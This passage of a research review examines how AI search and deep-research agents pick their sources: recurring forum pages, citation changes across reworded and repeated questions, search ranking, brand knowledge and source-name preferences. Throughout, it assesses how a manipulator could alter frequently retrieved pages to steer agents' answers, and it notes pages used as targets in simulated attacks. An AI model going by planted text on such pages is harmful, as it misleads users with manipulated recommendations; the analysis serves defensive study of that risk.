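| Muscle-building supplements | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight-loss supplements | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 176 | 54 | 163 | 40 |

A page counts as recurring if it comes up for just two questions, which is a low threshold. A page that came up for two of the 33 Xfinity questions has a recurrence of only 0.06, and a topic with more questions gives each page more chances to qualify. But the number of questions doesn't explain the whole pattern. STORM found 24 recurring pages for 11 questions about dating apps, and only three for 22 questions about cryptocurrency.

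Recurring pages made up at least 32% of Co-STORM's retrievals of user-generated pages and at least 36% for the other two systems. These figures are calculated from the totals by assuming that each recurring page came up only twice, so the true shares may be much higher.

A few pages returned far more often than twice. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing the vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. On video pages, the agents read only text such as the title and description. Co-STORM's most frequent page came up for 13 questions and STORM's for 16. Only topics with 22 or 33 questions have that many, so the recurrence of these pages was at most 0.59 and 0.73, respectively. Zhang and colleagues later used the most frequent pages as targets in simulated attacks.

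These results probably overstate how often user-generated pages return for questions in general. The researchers chose topics where forum content was likely and manipulation could do harm, and they note that these topics don't represent all web searches. The two health topics, both about supplements, showed almost no recurrence. For weight loss, 22 questions produced one recurring page in STORM and none in the other two systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other sources, such as health authorities' websites, dominate those results. One language model also wrote the rewordings, so they may resemble each other more than questions from 11 strangers would.

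The three agents shared many of their recurring pages. STORM's list included 37 of Co-STORM's 54 pages and 23 of OmniThink's 40. The Jaccard overlap between STORM and Co-STORM is only 0.20 because STORM's list is three times as long as Co-STORM's. Someone who alters one of the shared pages could reach more than one agent. But all three agents used the same search service, so the overlap doesn't show that these pages would also reach tools with other search engines. *Scoring With the Engine* compared four commercial tools and found that they cited almost none of the same pages.

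The best evidence that recurrence isn't limited to research prototypes comes from Gemini Deep Research, one of the commercial products that Zhang and colleagues tested. User-generated pages received 12.1% of its 5,157 citations, compared with 17% to 19% for the open agents. It cited 102 of these pages for more than one question in the same topic, with at least one such page in every topic, including the two on supplements. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 of the 33 questions in that topic (58%).

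By contrast, only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) went to user-generated pages. It may have retrieved forum threads without citing them, or its search may have avoided them. Either way, Gemini's result can't be assumed to hold for other deep-research products.

### Rewording a question

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives evidence that the cited sources change when a question is reworded. (This is a different team from Wen, Dong and colleagues, who defined document utilization.) The researchers wrote 30 questions about products, travel, health, technology, finance and food, and reworded each one once, changing about 13% of the words on average. They gave both versions to seven Gemini and OpenAI models and compared the sites cited in the answers.

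All three Gemini models cited a different set of sites for the two versions of every question. Gemini-3-flash had the highest mean Jaccard distance, at 0.869, so its two sets typically had very few sites in common. The means for the other two Gemini models were 0.68 and 0.70, and the mean for GPT-5.4 was 0.69.

GPT-4o looks like the most stable model, with a mean distance of 0.133, probably because it cited nothing for most questions and the researchers counted two answers without sources as identical. Its sites changed for four of the 30 pairs, and 4/30 is 0.133, so the distance for each of those four pairs must have been 1, the maximum. A model that tended to cite the same sites would be unlikely to replace all of them whenever it replaced any. Kirsten and colleagues also found a very low number of citations for GPT-4o, which fits this explanation.

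The same problem may affect the other OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, the pairs that changed at all had average distances of 0.82 to 0.89. The differences between models in this test may therefore reflect how often each model searches more than how consistently it returns to the same sites.

Sources changed less in an earlier test. For *Generative Engine Optimization*, Mahe Chen, Xiaoxuan Wang and colleagues (2025) compared answers to a base question with those to seven variants. Some variants added a requirement, such as direct quotations or a confidence score for each item, while others turned the question into a command or reduced it to keywords. For ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, the overlap in cited sites was often between 0.3 and 0.7. The balance between brands' own sites, independent publications and social media changed little. Translating the question changed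 the sources much more than rewording it did.

Ordinary Google results were usually less stable in that test. Their overlap was often near 0.1, although it rose to between 0.5 and 0.73 for many of the commands and keyword versions. One possible reason is that Google searches for the whole text it receives, while an AI search tool writes its own queries and can leave out wording that would disrupt an ordinary search, such as a request for confidence scores.

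Even as evidence about wording alone, the two tests conflict. Some sites could return regularly at an overlap of 0.3 to 0.7, but there is much less room for that at 0.13, the overlap implied by Gemini-3-flash's distance. The tests also used different kinds of variants, since asking for quotations changes the task and light rewording shouldn't.

### Asking the identical question again

Researchers can't attribute a difference between two answers to rewording until they know how much answers vary when the question stays the same. Wen and colleagues report no reruns of the unchanged questions, so their distances combine the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs.

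To separate the two, researchers could ask each version several times and calculate

rewording effect = ½ × (overlap among runs of version A + overlap among runs of version B) − overlap between A and B.

Suppose repeated runs of the same version of a question have an average source overlap of 0.40, and runs of different versions have an overlap of 0.35. Rewording then lowers the overlap by only 0.05. Researchers who ran each version only once would measure a distance (1 minus the overlap) of about 0.65 and might attribute all of it to the wording.

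In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) used this calculation to compare tools and countries, but not wordings. They sent 200 prompts 50 times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from both Germany and the United States, collecting 60,000 responses between 11 and 14 July 2026. They mainly compared the items listed in each answer, such as recommended products. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching to another tool lowered the similarity of these lists by an average of 0.18 more than rerunning the same tool did. Switching country lowered it by less than 0.04.

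The sites cited or displayed in two answers to the same prompt had a mean overlap of 0.54 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.85 for Perplexity. Gemini's figure covers only about half of the combinations of prompt and country, because many of its answers showed no sources. The runs of a prompt were typically minutes apart, so new or edited web pages can explain very little of the variation.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* describes a test of reruns over a longer period. Ronald Sielinski of the firm IQRush asked Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity about bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear on nine consecutive days in February 2026. Each topic had 200 questions, including some duplicates. Together, these studies give a rough baseline for the rewording test.

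| Overlap in cited sites | Reworded question (Wen and colleagues) | Same question on different days (*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*) | Same question within minutes (Busch-Geertsema and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.13 to 0.32 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI | 0.31 to 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | not tested | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For two of the three Gemini models, the overlap after rewording (0.30 and 0.32) is almost exactly what Sielinski found when the question didn't change. GPT-5.4's overlap of 0.31 is only slightly below the range for SearchGPT. So lightly rewording a question may change the sources little more than repeating it does. The third Gemini model, Gemini-3-flash, had an overlap of only 0.13, which may reflect a real sensitivity to wording.

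This comparison is inconclusive because the studies used different questions and model versions, and the figures in the middle column are medians while the others are means. But it does show why the distance of 0.869 is weak evidence about rewording: much of that distance would probably have appeared even if the questions had not been reworded.

Perplexity's results differ between the two rerun studies. This may be partly due to the time between runs, and partly because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted every source that Perplexity displayed, since it doesn't mark which ones it cited. They also found that Perplexity used a single search query across all repeats in 298 of its 400 combinations of prompt and country, while ChatGPT did so in only two of 400. A tool that sends the same query each time is more likely to find the same pages.

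An agent can give different answers from the same sources, or similar answers from different ones. In *Ask Again*, two answers to the same prompt named a different item first 32% of the time. Answers from the same tool that shared more sites were only slightly more alike, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.11. When two ChatGPT answers used the same query, the similarity of their ordered lists averaged 0.82 if they cited the same sites and 0.77 if the cited sites differed. So someone whose page appears in every run can't count on the product it promotes appearing every time.

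Kirsten and colleagues found a similar instability in answers classed as yes, no or mixed. When they repeated the questions after five minutes, 9% to 27% of the answers changed category, depending on the system. They had set the models' randomness to zero wherever the system allowed it.

All of these rerun tests used short answers. In a small test of deep research, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* also found that most references changed between runs. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how much their agents' source lists changed when they reran an unaltered question, so the pages that recurred in their study can't be compared directly with a rerun baseline.

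### How a page can return while the list changes

The average distance between answers can be large even when a few sources appear in every answer. Suppose ten rewordings of a question produce ten answers, each citing ten sites. The same two sites appear in every answer, and the other eight are new each time. Any two answers together cite 18 different sites and share two, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/18 = 0.89, slightly more than Gemini-3-flash's average, but the two repeated sites each have a recurrence of 1.

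The same distance can arise without any dominant site. Thirty sites could each appear in three of the ten answers, with every pair of answers sharing exactly two sites. Each answer would contain nine of these sites and a tenth that appears in no other answer. Every pair would again have a distance of 0.89, but no site would have a recurrence above 0.3. A manipulator using one site could therefore reach at most three of the ten answers, compared with all ten in the first case.

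The example shows that recurrence and distance can both be high. It doesn't show that Gemini, or any other tool, behaves like the first case. Wen and colleagues wrote only one rewording per question, so their data can't show whether a site would have returned across ten rewordings. They also compared sites rather than pages.

Measurements from deployed tools suggest something between the two cases. In Sielinski's test, 142 to 157 sites per topic appeared in Gemini's citations on all nine days, while 239 to 713 appeared on only one. About three times as many sites appeared on all nine days as on exactly eight, which suggests a distinct core rather than a smooth decline from common to rare. However, a site needed only one citation among roughly 200 answers per day to belong to this core, so it was a regular source for the topic but not necessarily for any one question.

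A site's share of citations can also stay fairly steady while individual answers change. When Sielinski sent the running-gear questions to Perplexity 25 times at ten-minute intervals, the most cited site, runnersworld.com, received between 12.0% and 14.6% of the citations. SearchGPT's most cited site, tomsguide.com, ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. Gemini was more volatile, and the shares of several of its leading sites rose and fell sharply from one sample to the next.

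The best evidence on individual pages comes from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026). Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet providers in the United States every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, using small models through each company's API. They collected 143,249 answers and 396,188 citations. When they later asked ChatGPT the same questions twice in one day, the overlap in cited pages was only 15%.

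Yet the pages' citation totals were highly repeatable. Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations on odd and even days separately, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.82. Pages cited often on odd days were usually cited often on even days too, even though any two answers might have little in common. This is possible partly because ChatGPT cited only about two pages per answer during the 90 days. If it alternates among several pages, each can be cited often even when two particular answers have no pages in common.

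This supports the idea that a tool can repeatedly use certain pages even when its answers vary. But a page can build up a high total across many different questions, which is not the same as the recurrence that Zhang and colleagues measured. A direct test would put many wordings of one question to the same tool, run each wording several times, and track individual pages. None of these studies does all three.

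### Change over weeks and months

The same search may return different pages a month later. Kirsten and colleagues sent the same queries twice in the summer of 2025, about two months apart. The links in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. If the lists were equally long, about 31% of the links in one AI Overview would have appeared in the other, compared with 62% for ordinary search. The answers covered largely the same range of concepts, so different pages seem to have supplied similar information.

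Two collections aren't enough to determine how much of this change happened because two months had passed, because some of the links in an AI Overview would probably have changed within minutes. To address this, Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into six two-week windows and measured how consistent the citations were within a window before comparing windows.

One study examined why some pages on a website receive more citations than others, and how much of that difference persists. Within a two-week window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable. The portion of variation shared between one window and the next was lower, at 47% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, it was 29% for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and zero for Perplexity. Perplexity's figures are the least reliable, because 96% of its answers in this collection cited nothing.

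The high correlation between odd and even days is consistent with this decline because both sets of days span the whole summer. A page cited often in July and not at all in September would still have similar totals in both.

Past citations still helped predict later ones. For 300 of the questions, Chen and Koudas used data from the first 60 days to predict which of the competing pages the tools would cite in the last 30. A model based on how well each page matched the question and how often other questions led to it explained about 6% of the choices for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Adding the page's earlier citations for the same question raised this to 19% for ChatGPT and 26% for Gemini. Pages that a tool had often cited for a question kept some advantage, although much of their early lead had disappeared by the end of the summer.

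This limits what anyone can conclude from the recurring pages that Zhang and colleagues found. They didn't test whether the same pages would come up later, and they call that an open question. Search engines also take time to register an edit to a page. By the time an agent sees the altered text, the page may come up less often, and a manipulator would have to keep checking which pages still return. The home-internet questions cover a single market, though, so the decline may be faster or slower for restaurants or dating apps.

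Whole platforms can also come to be cited much less often over time. Ahrefs, a marketing-data firm, tracked ChatGPT's citations in a 2026 series and found that the share of answers citing Reddit fell from roughly 20% to 2.3%. Wikipedia's share fell from 14% to 2.9%, while official and licensed sources gained.

The Ahrefs figures measure the share of answers that cite a site, not the site's share of all citations. If each answer contains several links, a site can appear in one answer in five and still receive only a few percent of all citations. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 3.2% of ChatGPT's citations that went to Wikipedia in the ten-tool audit by Liu and colleagues. Changes in the questions Ahrefs tracks, or in how often ChatGPT searches, could also affect the figures over time.

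If the fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit persists, posting a thread there is a much less promising way to get cited by ChatGPT than older audits suggest. Other tools may not have moved away from Reddit. In the summer of 2026, Reddit still received 13% of Gemini's citations in Chen and Koudas's collection, even though the questions were about internet providers and the companies' own websites were available as sources.

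A fall in citations may also exaggerate the fall in what ChatGPT reads. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's searches often returned Reddit threads that it rarely cited. A Reddit thread's odds of being cited were 0.3 times those of other pages at the same position in the search results.

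## Why some sources are retrieved and chosen

Before an answer can cite a page, a search has to return it and the model has to pick it from the results. The model's training can affect both steps, and so can decisions made outside the model, such as which crawlers a website blocks. All of these could explain why some sources keep turning up, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

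### The search step

To distinguish the pages a model finds from the pages it uses, Chen and Koudas sent their 651 questions about home internet through OpenAI's and Google's APIs again, 13 times on 11 days up to 7 October 2026. OpenAI's API returned the model's queries and a ranked list of the pages found. Google's returned the queries but only the sources Gemini used, and the researchers had no repeat runs for Perplexity. The findings about ranking therefore apply only to ChatGPT, specifically to GPT-5.4 nano, the small model they used.

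All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited in the replay were in its own search results. ChatGPT received an average of 26 pages per question and cited three, mostly from near the top. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. A page that came up in several searches for the same answer had 10.8 times the odds of being cited.

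The researchers then counted how often each page appeared in the replayed results and how often it ranked in the top five. These counts explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT had cited different pages of the same website during the earlier 90 days. Page properties, such as length, headings and similarity to the questions, explained 2.8%. When the researchers shuffled the search counts among pages of the same site, they explained only 0.05%, so the link is not due to chance.

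The comparison somewhat favours retrieval because it is the last stage before citation, so anything that makes a page easier to find, including its text, will show up as a retrieval effect. The 32% shows the stage at which pages are selected or dropped, but not why the search returned them. The gap was also less certain in a second market, software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, where retrieval explained 30% and page properties 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

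Little is known about what drives the ranking. ChatGPT wrote about four short queries per question, kept 43% of the question's words, and added the current year to 23% of its queries. Its ranking correlated weakly with closeness in meaning (0.20) and even more weakly with shared words (0.08).

ChatGPT's search ranks pages differently from Google and Bing. For the same queries, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's first 50 results, and 99% were missing from Bing's first 30. But about half of the retrieved pages came from websites that appeared in Google's first 50, so ChatGPT often finds the same sites as Google but different pages on them. A page's high position on Google is therefore a poor guide to whether ChatGPT will find it.

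Search ranking also determines the order in which the model reads the results. To test whether order matters by itself, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated each source through all eight positions. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers regardless of position. ChatGPT's model therefore favors top-ranked pages partly because they come first. But pages that originally ranked higher were still cited more often after the rotation, so they also seem to have suited the model better.

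### Page features that only seemed to help

GEO firms often advise publishers to add an FAQ section, a summary box or structured data (code that labels a page's content for machines). Pages with these features get more citations, but they tend to be on websites that get more citations anyway.

Suppose a large internet provider has 100 pages, 60 of them with an FAQ block, and every page gets 10 citations. A small blog also has 100 pages, 20 of them with an FAQ block, and every page gets 2. Across both sites, pages with an FAQ block average 8 citations and pages without one average 4.7, even though the block makes no difference on either site.

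Chen and Koudas avoided this problem by comparing pages only with other pages of the same website. Their model was

log₂(1 + citations) = site baseline + effects of page features + error.

The baseline accounts for everything a site's pages share, such as the site's popularity. The researchers fitted the model to 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites, each page with at least two citations.

| Feature | More citations, comparing all pages | More citations, comparing pages of the same site |
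|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | 18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Named author | 14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | 7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | 11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Much as in the example, FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites, compared with 23% in the least-cited quarter.

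Only two of the 14 features passed all five of the researchers' statistical checks, and both measure how well a page matches the questions. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations than other pages on the same site, and a title that was closer by the same amount was associated with 14.1% more. A closer title did not increase citations from ChatGPT, probably because ChatGPT searches with its own queries instead of the user's words.

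Matching seems to matter more for getting into the results at all. When Chen and Koudas compared cited pages on the internet providers' sites with pages there that no tool had cited, the same improvement in the best paragraph multiplied a page's odds of citation by 11.9. Content therefore still matters despite the 2.8%, but once pages are relevant enough to be cited, their measured properties do little to predict which of them get cited most.

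These results are still correlations. Two pages on the same site can differ in ways nobody measured, and a company might add FAQ blocks to pages that were already doing badly. A trial that added the blocks to randomly chosen pages would be more convincing.

### What the model already knows

A model that learned about a brand in training can search for it by name before reading anything, and that search will naturally return pages about the brand. Chen and Koudas asked the models, with search switched off, which brands and websites they would recommend for each question. When ChatGPT's model had named a brand for a question, ChatGPT included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% when the model hadn't named it. Overall, 28% of ChatGPT's queries contained a brand that the user hadn't mentioned, compared with 5% of Gemini's.

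Websites that the model named without searching ranked higher in ChatGPT's search results, and they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited at the same rank. They supplied 47% of its citations. Sites the model named for a different question supplied 25%, so well-known sites would have supplied some of the 47% anyway.

ChatGPT may also choose a website before it searches by limiting a query to that site. Searchable, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, reports in *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) that such queries rose from 0.2% to 18% of the total on 8 August 2026. In 91% of the answers that used them, ChatGPT ran a broader search first, so it may have picked up the site names from the results.

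DEJAN's *site fanouts* (2026) found no such jump in queries from OpenAI's API, where the share for August was 0.14%. DEJAN suggests that the API may behave differently from the consumer product, or that the two sets of prompts may differ too much to be compared. Different model versions may also explain the discrepancy. The jump coincided with the rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Willison's *ChatGPT search now uses the site* (2026), while DEJAN's August queries all came from GPT-5.5.

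ChatGPT often names brands that don't appear on any page it cites. In Chen and Koudas's data, this was true of 46% of its mentions of brands that the user hadn't named. Some of these mentions may have come from pages that the model read but didn't cite, rather than from memory. But among brands with equal support from cited pages, those that the model had named without searching had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer as those it hadn't.

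*Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, which draws on a practitioner's records of ChatGPT's network traffic, reports a similar pattern. Brands in ChatGPT's first query appeared in 68.9% of final answers, compared with 2.1% for brands that came up only in the search results. This comparison exaggerates the role of the model's memory, because search results contain many names that nobody would recommend and a model is likely to start with the brands that fit the question best.

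Experiments give firmer evidence that names matter. Chen and Koudas wrote product profiles of equal length and put five of them in each prompt, along with an excerpt about each product from another publisher. They showed or hid the brand names and the publishers' names separately, then measured how often the model ranked each product in its top three. For ChatGPT's model, showing the brand names changed these rates 2.1 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did, and for Gemini's, 3.3 times as much. For publishers' names, the figures were 1.3 and 1.6, respectively.

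A known name could hurt a company as well as help it. With ChatGPT's model, Spectrum's rate fell by 33 percentage points when its name was visible, while Google Fiber's rose by 12. Spectrum is mainly a cable company and many of the questions concerned fiber internet, so the model may have been using relevant knowledge. Such knowledge can't explain the results of another version of the test, in which the model was told in the prompt that the names were random. The same profile still made ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

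Sources seem to have more influence when the model knows little about a subject. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o, an older model, to rank well-known things, such as cars, and less familiar ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto. Shuffling the search snippets moved well-known items by an average of 2.3 places and less familiar ones by 4.2. Swapping two names throughout the snippets moved them by 2.6 and 4.6 places, respectively.

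Swapping two names should mainly affect those two items, so much of the movement across the whole list probably reflects unstable rankings rather than careful use of the evidence. Even so, Chen and Koudas found the same contrast in production tools. The odds that ChatGPT would name a little-known software vendor were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with 4.2 times as high for large internet providers. A false recommendation may therefore work better for an obscure product than for a famous one, if the search finds it.

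### Preferences for particular sources

Models often favour one source over another even when both offer equally good information. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets' names. When asked which story had higher journalistic standards, many models repeatedly chose certain outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets.

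The researchers then tested the models on coverage of 3,855 real events from AllSides, a site that puts left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. For each event, the models chose one article with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

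Some of these preferences make sense. When models compared research papers, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. Others depend on how the name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by imitating a favoured name.

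Those tests gave models a fixed set of articles. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 agent models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers, using 4,822 requests. Each search returned up to ten results, and the agent could select several or search again.

To compare sources fairly, Song and colleagues looked for pairs of results that met the same requirements, such as two hotels that were both within budget and near the station. A language model judged whether the results met the same requirements without seeing their sources. The researchers also rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. They then estimated how much more or less often an agent would choose a result from a given source than an equally suitable one from an average source.

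All 12 models favoured some sources and avoided others in each of the three domains. For the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs showed a significant preference. The median preference was +15 percentage points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 models favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh a better match to the request. The researchers looked at pairs of results where one met exactly one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent chose the worse one 68% of the time in the median case. When the sources were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

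The contrast between 68% and 2% probably overstates the effect of a source's name. Song and colleagues used the same runs to identify the favoured sources and to measure the gap, so some of the gap results from how they chose the sources. A Booking.com result may also have a clearer description or better reviews than an Expedia result that meets the same listed requirements.

When the researchers hid web addresses and source names, the models' preferences for certain sources weakened but did not disappear. Restoring them raised the average score of favoured sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sources by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of this change.

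The researchers also took pairs of equally suitable results and swapped their source names, leaving the text unchanged. The same result did better under a favoured source's name in every model and domain. The gain ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for academic papers, and 3 to 24 for hotels. This is strong evidence that the name itself matters, though how much depends on the model and the task.

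Song and colleagues propose two origins for these preferences:

- **Training.** A model may learn to use a source as a shortcut if that source often accompanies the better answer. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding the choice that better met the request. When an invented shop had the better product in 80% of pairs, the models later chose it 70% to 75% of the time over an equally good alternative. When it had the better product in only 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. Balanced training kept the figure near 50%.
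- **Missing information.** If a result doesn't give a price, a model may assume that a familiar shop is cheap. Adding the same price to both products made five models choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

The training experiment shows that this mechanism can work, but not that it produced the preferences in commercial models. Missing prices can't fully explain those preferences, because Qwen3.5-27B chose the favoured shop 96% of the time before the researchers added prices and about 94% of the time afterwards.

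Khan and colleagues could not explain the models' rankings of outlets by how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Two models built on the same base model also had markedly different preferences, which suggests that later stages of training matter, though the researchers don't identify a cause.

Both studies seem to conflict with Chen and Koudas, who found that publishers' names had little effect. This is probably because the tasks differed. In the shopping and hotel tests, the source is part of what the user gets, since buying from Walmart differs from buying from an unknown shop. Khan and colleagues explicitly asked about journalistic standards. Chen and Koudas asked models to rank products, and the publisher was only the origin of an excerpt. That is closer to how a research agent uses evidence, though they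 tested only two small models.

### Search services, blocked crawlers and licences

A model can't choose a page that its search doesn't return. *Navigating the Shift* found that social and community sites made up 1% of Claude's citations for questions about consumer electronics, compared with 34% of Google's ordinary results. The search results may explain this gap better than any tendency of the model to avoid forums, since Reddit was not among the leading sites in the Claude search results that Amani and colleagues analysed.

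Agents that use the same search service may therefore find the same sources, as the three open agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often did. *DRBench Pro* (2026) evaluated another open agent, LangChain's Open Deep Research, with the search service Tavily. Other agents that use Tavily probably see similar pages, but neither study tested this by changing only the search service.

Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Reputable news sites do this far more often than sites that spread misinformation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar figure of just under 60% for the 500 largest news sites, and less than 10% for leading retailers.

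Many of the blocks that websites place on AI crawlers apply to those that collect training data rather than those used for search, so they don't necessarily push AI tools towards worse sources. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 6.0% to 6.5% of websites blocked the crawlers that Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic use to answer questions, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler.

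Crawlers can also ignore the file. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which the internet company Cloudflare caught Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had barred its crawler. In Chen and Koudas's data, 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited were on sites that barred its search crawler, and 19.9% of the pages Gemini cited were on sites that barred Google's. Some of those sites may have added the block after the tool indexed the page. The figures show that blocking doesn't reliably keep a page from being cited, but Chen and Koudas don't say how many comparable uncited pages had a block, so it's unclear whether blocking reduces citations.

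Licensing deals may give some publishers an advantage. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's partners include News Corp, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and Reddit. Some news outlets block all the popular AI crawlers except their licensing partner's, which affects which tools can read them. None of these works compares a publisher's citations before and after a deal, so any effect on citations is an inference.

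Reddit's experience suggests that a licence doesn't guarantee citations. Search Engine Journal notes that Reddit has had a data agreement with OpenAI since May 2024. Yet Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) cites data from the tracking firm Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026.

### Reddit threads that ChatGPT retrieves but doesn't cite

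ChatGPT may retrieve a lot of Reddit content without citing it. In *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, Linehan (2026) used Ahrefs data to see which retrieved pages ChatGPT cited. Each page had a label showing which channel supplied it. ChatGPT cited 88.46% of pages from general search, but only 1.93% of the 16.2 million items from a separate Reddit feed. That feed supplied 67.8% of everything ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite.

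The 1.93% excludes Reddit threads found through general search, which are counted under that channel, so it is not the citation rate for Reddit as a whole. ChatGPT cited about half of all retrieved pages in this study, a far larger share than Amani and colleagues found, so the two studies probably counted different things as retrieved or cited.

Linehan concludes that ChatGPT uses Reddit extensively to understand topics and gauge opinion, without crediting it. That is plausible, since Amani and colleagues found many claims supported only by uncited results. But Linehan also points out that ChatGPT may choose which pages to open from their titles or snippets, so it may never have opened most of these threads. Showing that the threads influenced an answer would require testing whether the answer changes without them.

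The gap between what ChatGPT fetches and what it cites also varies by question. In August 2026, Search Engine Journal published a practitioner's records of four ChatGPT queries from one account. For a question about live chat software, ChatGPT fetched 221 pages, including 84 Reddit threads, but none of its 11 citations were to Reddit. For tips on selling through the shopping app Whatnot, it fetched 71 pages, including 48 Reddit threads, and six of its eight citations were to Reddit. The practitioner guesses that ChatGPT cites Reddit when there are few other good sources. These two cases fit that guess, but many more are needed to test it.

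The same records cast doubt on one explanation for Reddit's fall in August, which is that Bing had stopped showing Reddit. Many marketers believe Bing supplies ChatGPT's results. Bing's results page for the Whatnot query contained no Reddit links, but ChatGPT still found 48 Reddit threads, so it must have another way to find them.

The other explanation is that ChatGPT lost access to Reddit. Searchable infers this because ChatGPT's searches for Reddit fell by 25% while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. Threads still appeared in the records after the fall, so any loss of access was incomplete. Willison found no instruction to avoid Reddit in leaked copies of ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its own data, although Searchable recorded a fall at the same time.

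### Does "trust" describe these choices?

Trusting a source means relying on it because it seems reliable. Most of ChatGPT's citation choices don't need to be explained by trust. Chen and Koudas measured how well different kinds of information predicted which pages ChatGPT would cite from a list of search results. They used a score where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Search rank alone scored 0.27. Adding all the page properties, along with how well each page matched the question and the queries, raised the score only to 0.33.

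Much of the trust that agents seem to place in sources therefore probably reflects search ranking. Reddit's fall supports this. Its threads can't have become much less reliable within a week, so a change in how ChatGPT searches or selects sources explains the fall better than a new judgement about Reddit does.

But search ranking and the model's preferences aren't fully separate. If the model includes a familiar brand in its query, the search results already reflect what the model learned in training. The score of 0.33 is also low enough that unmeasured factors could have a large influence.

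The label-swapping experiments come closer to showing trust, because the models relied on a name when the content was the same. Khan and colleagues also tested signs of quality, and found that the models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. The models were less consistent about age, often treating "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of years. A shortcut learned from training data would explain both results at least as well as a judgement of reliability.

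Search is the best-supported explanation for which web pages get cited, followed by the model's knowledge of brands and sites. Source labels clearly affect which products, hotels and articles a model selects, but their effect on the evidence in a research report is less certain. Access limits what a tool can find, though nobody has measured how much of the reliance on a few sources it causes. A manipulator may therefore gain more from adding text to a page that searches already return than from building a reputable site. That may be less true of deep-research agents, which the replay didn't cover and which can check a claim with further searches.

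## What one altered page can do in simulated attacks

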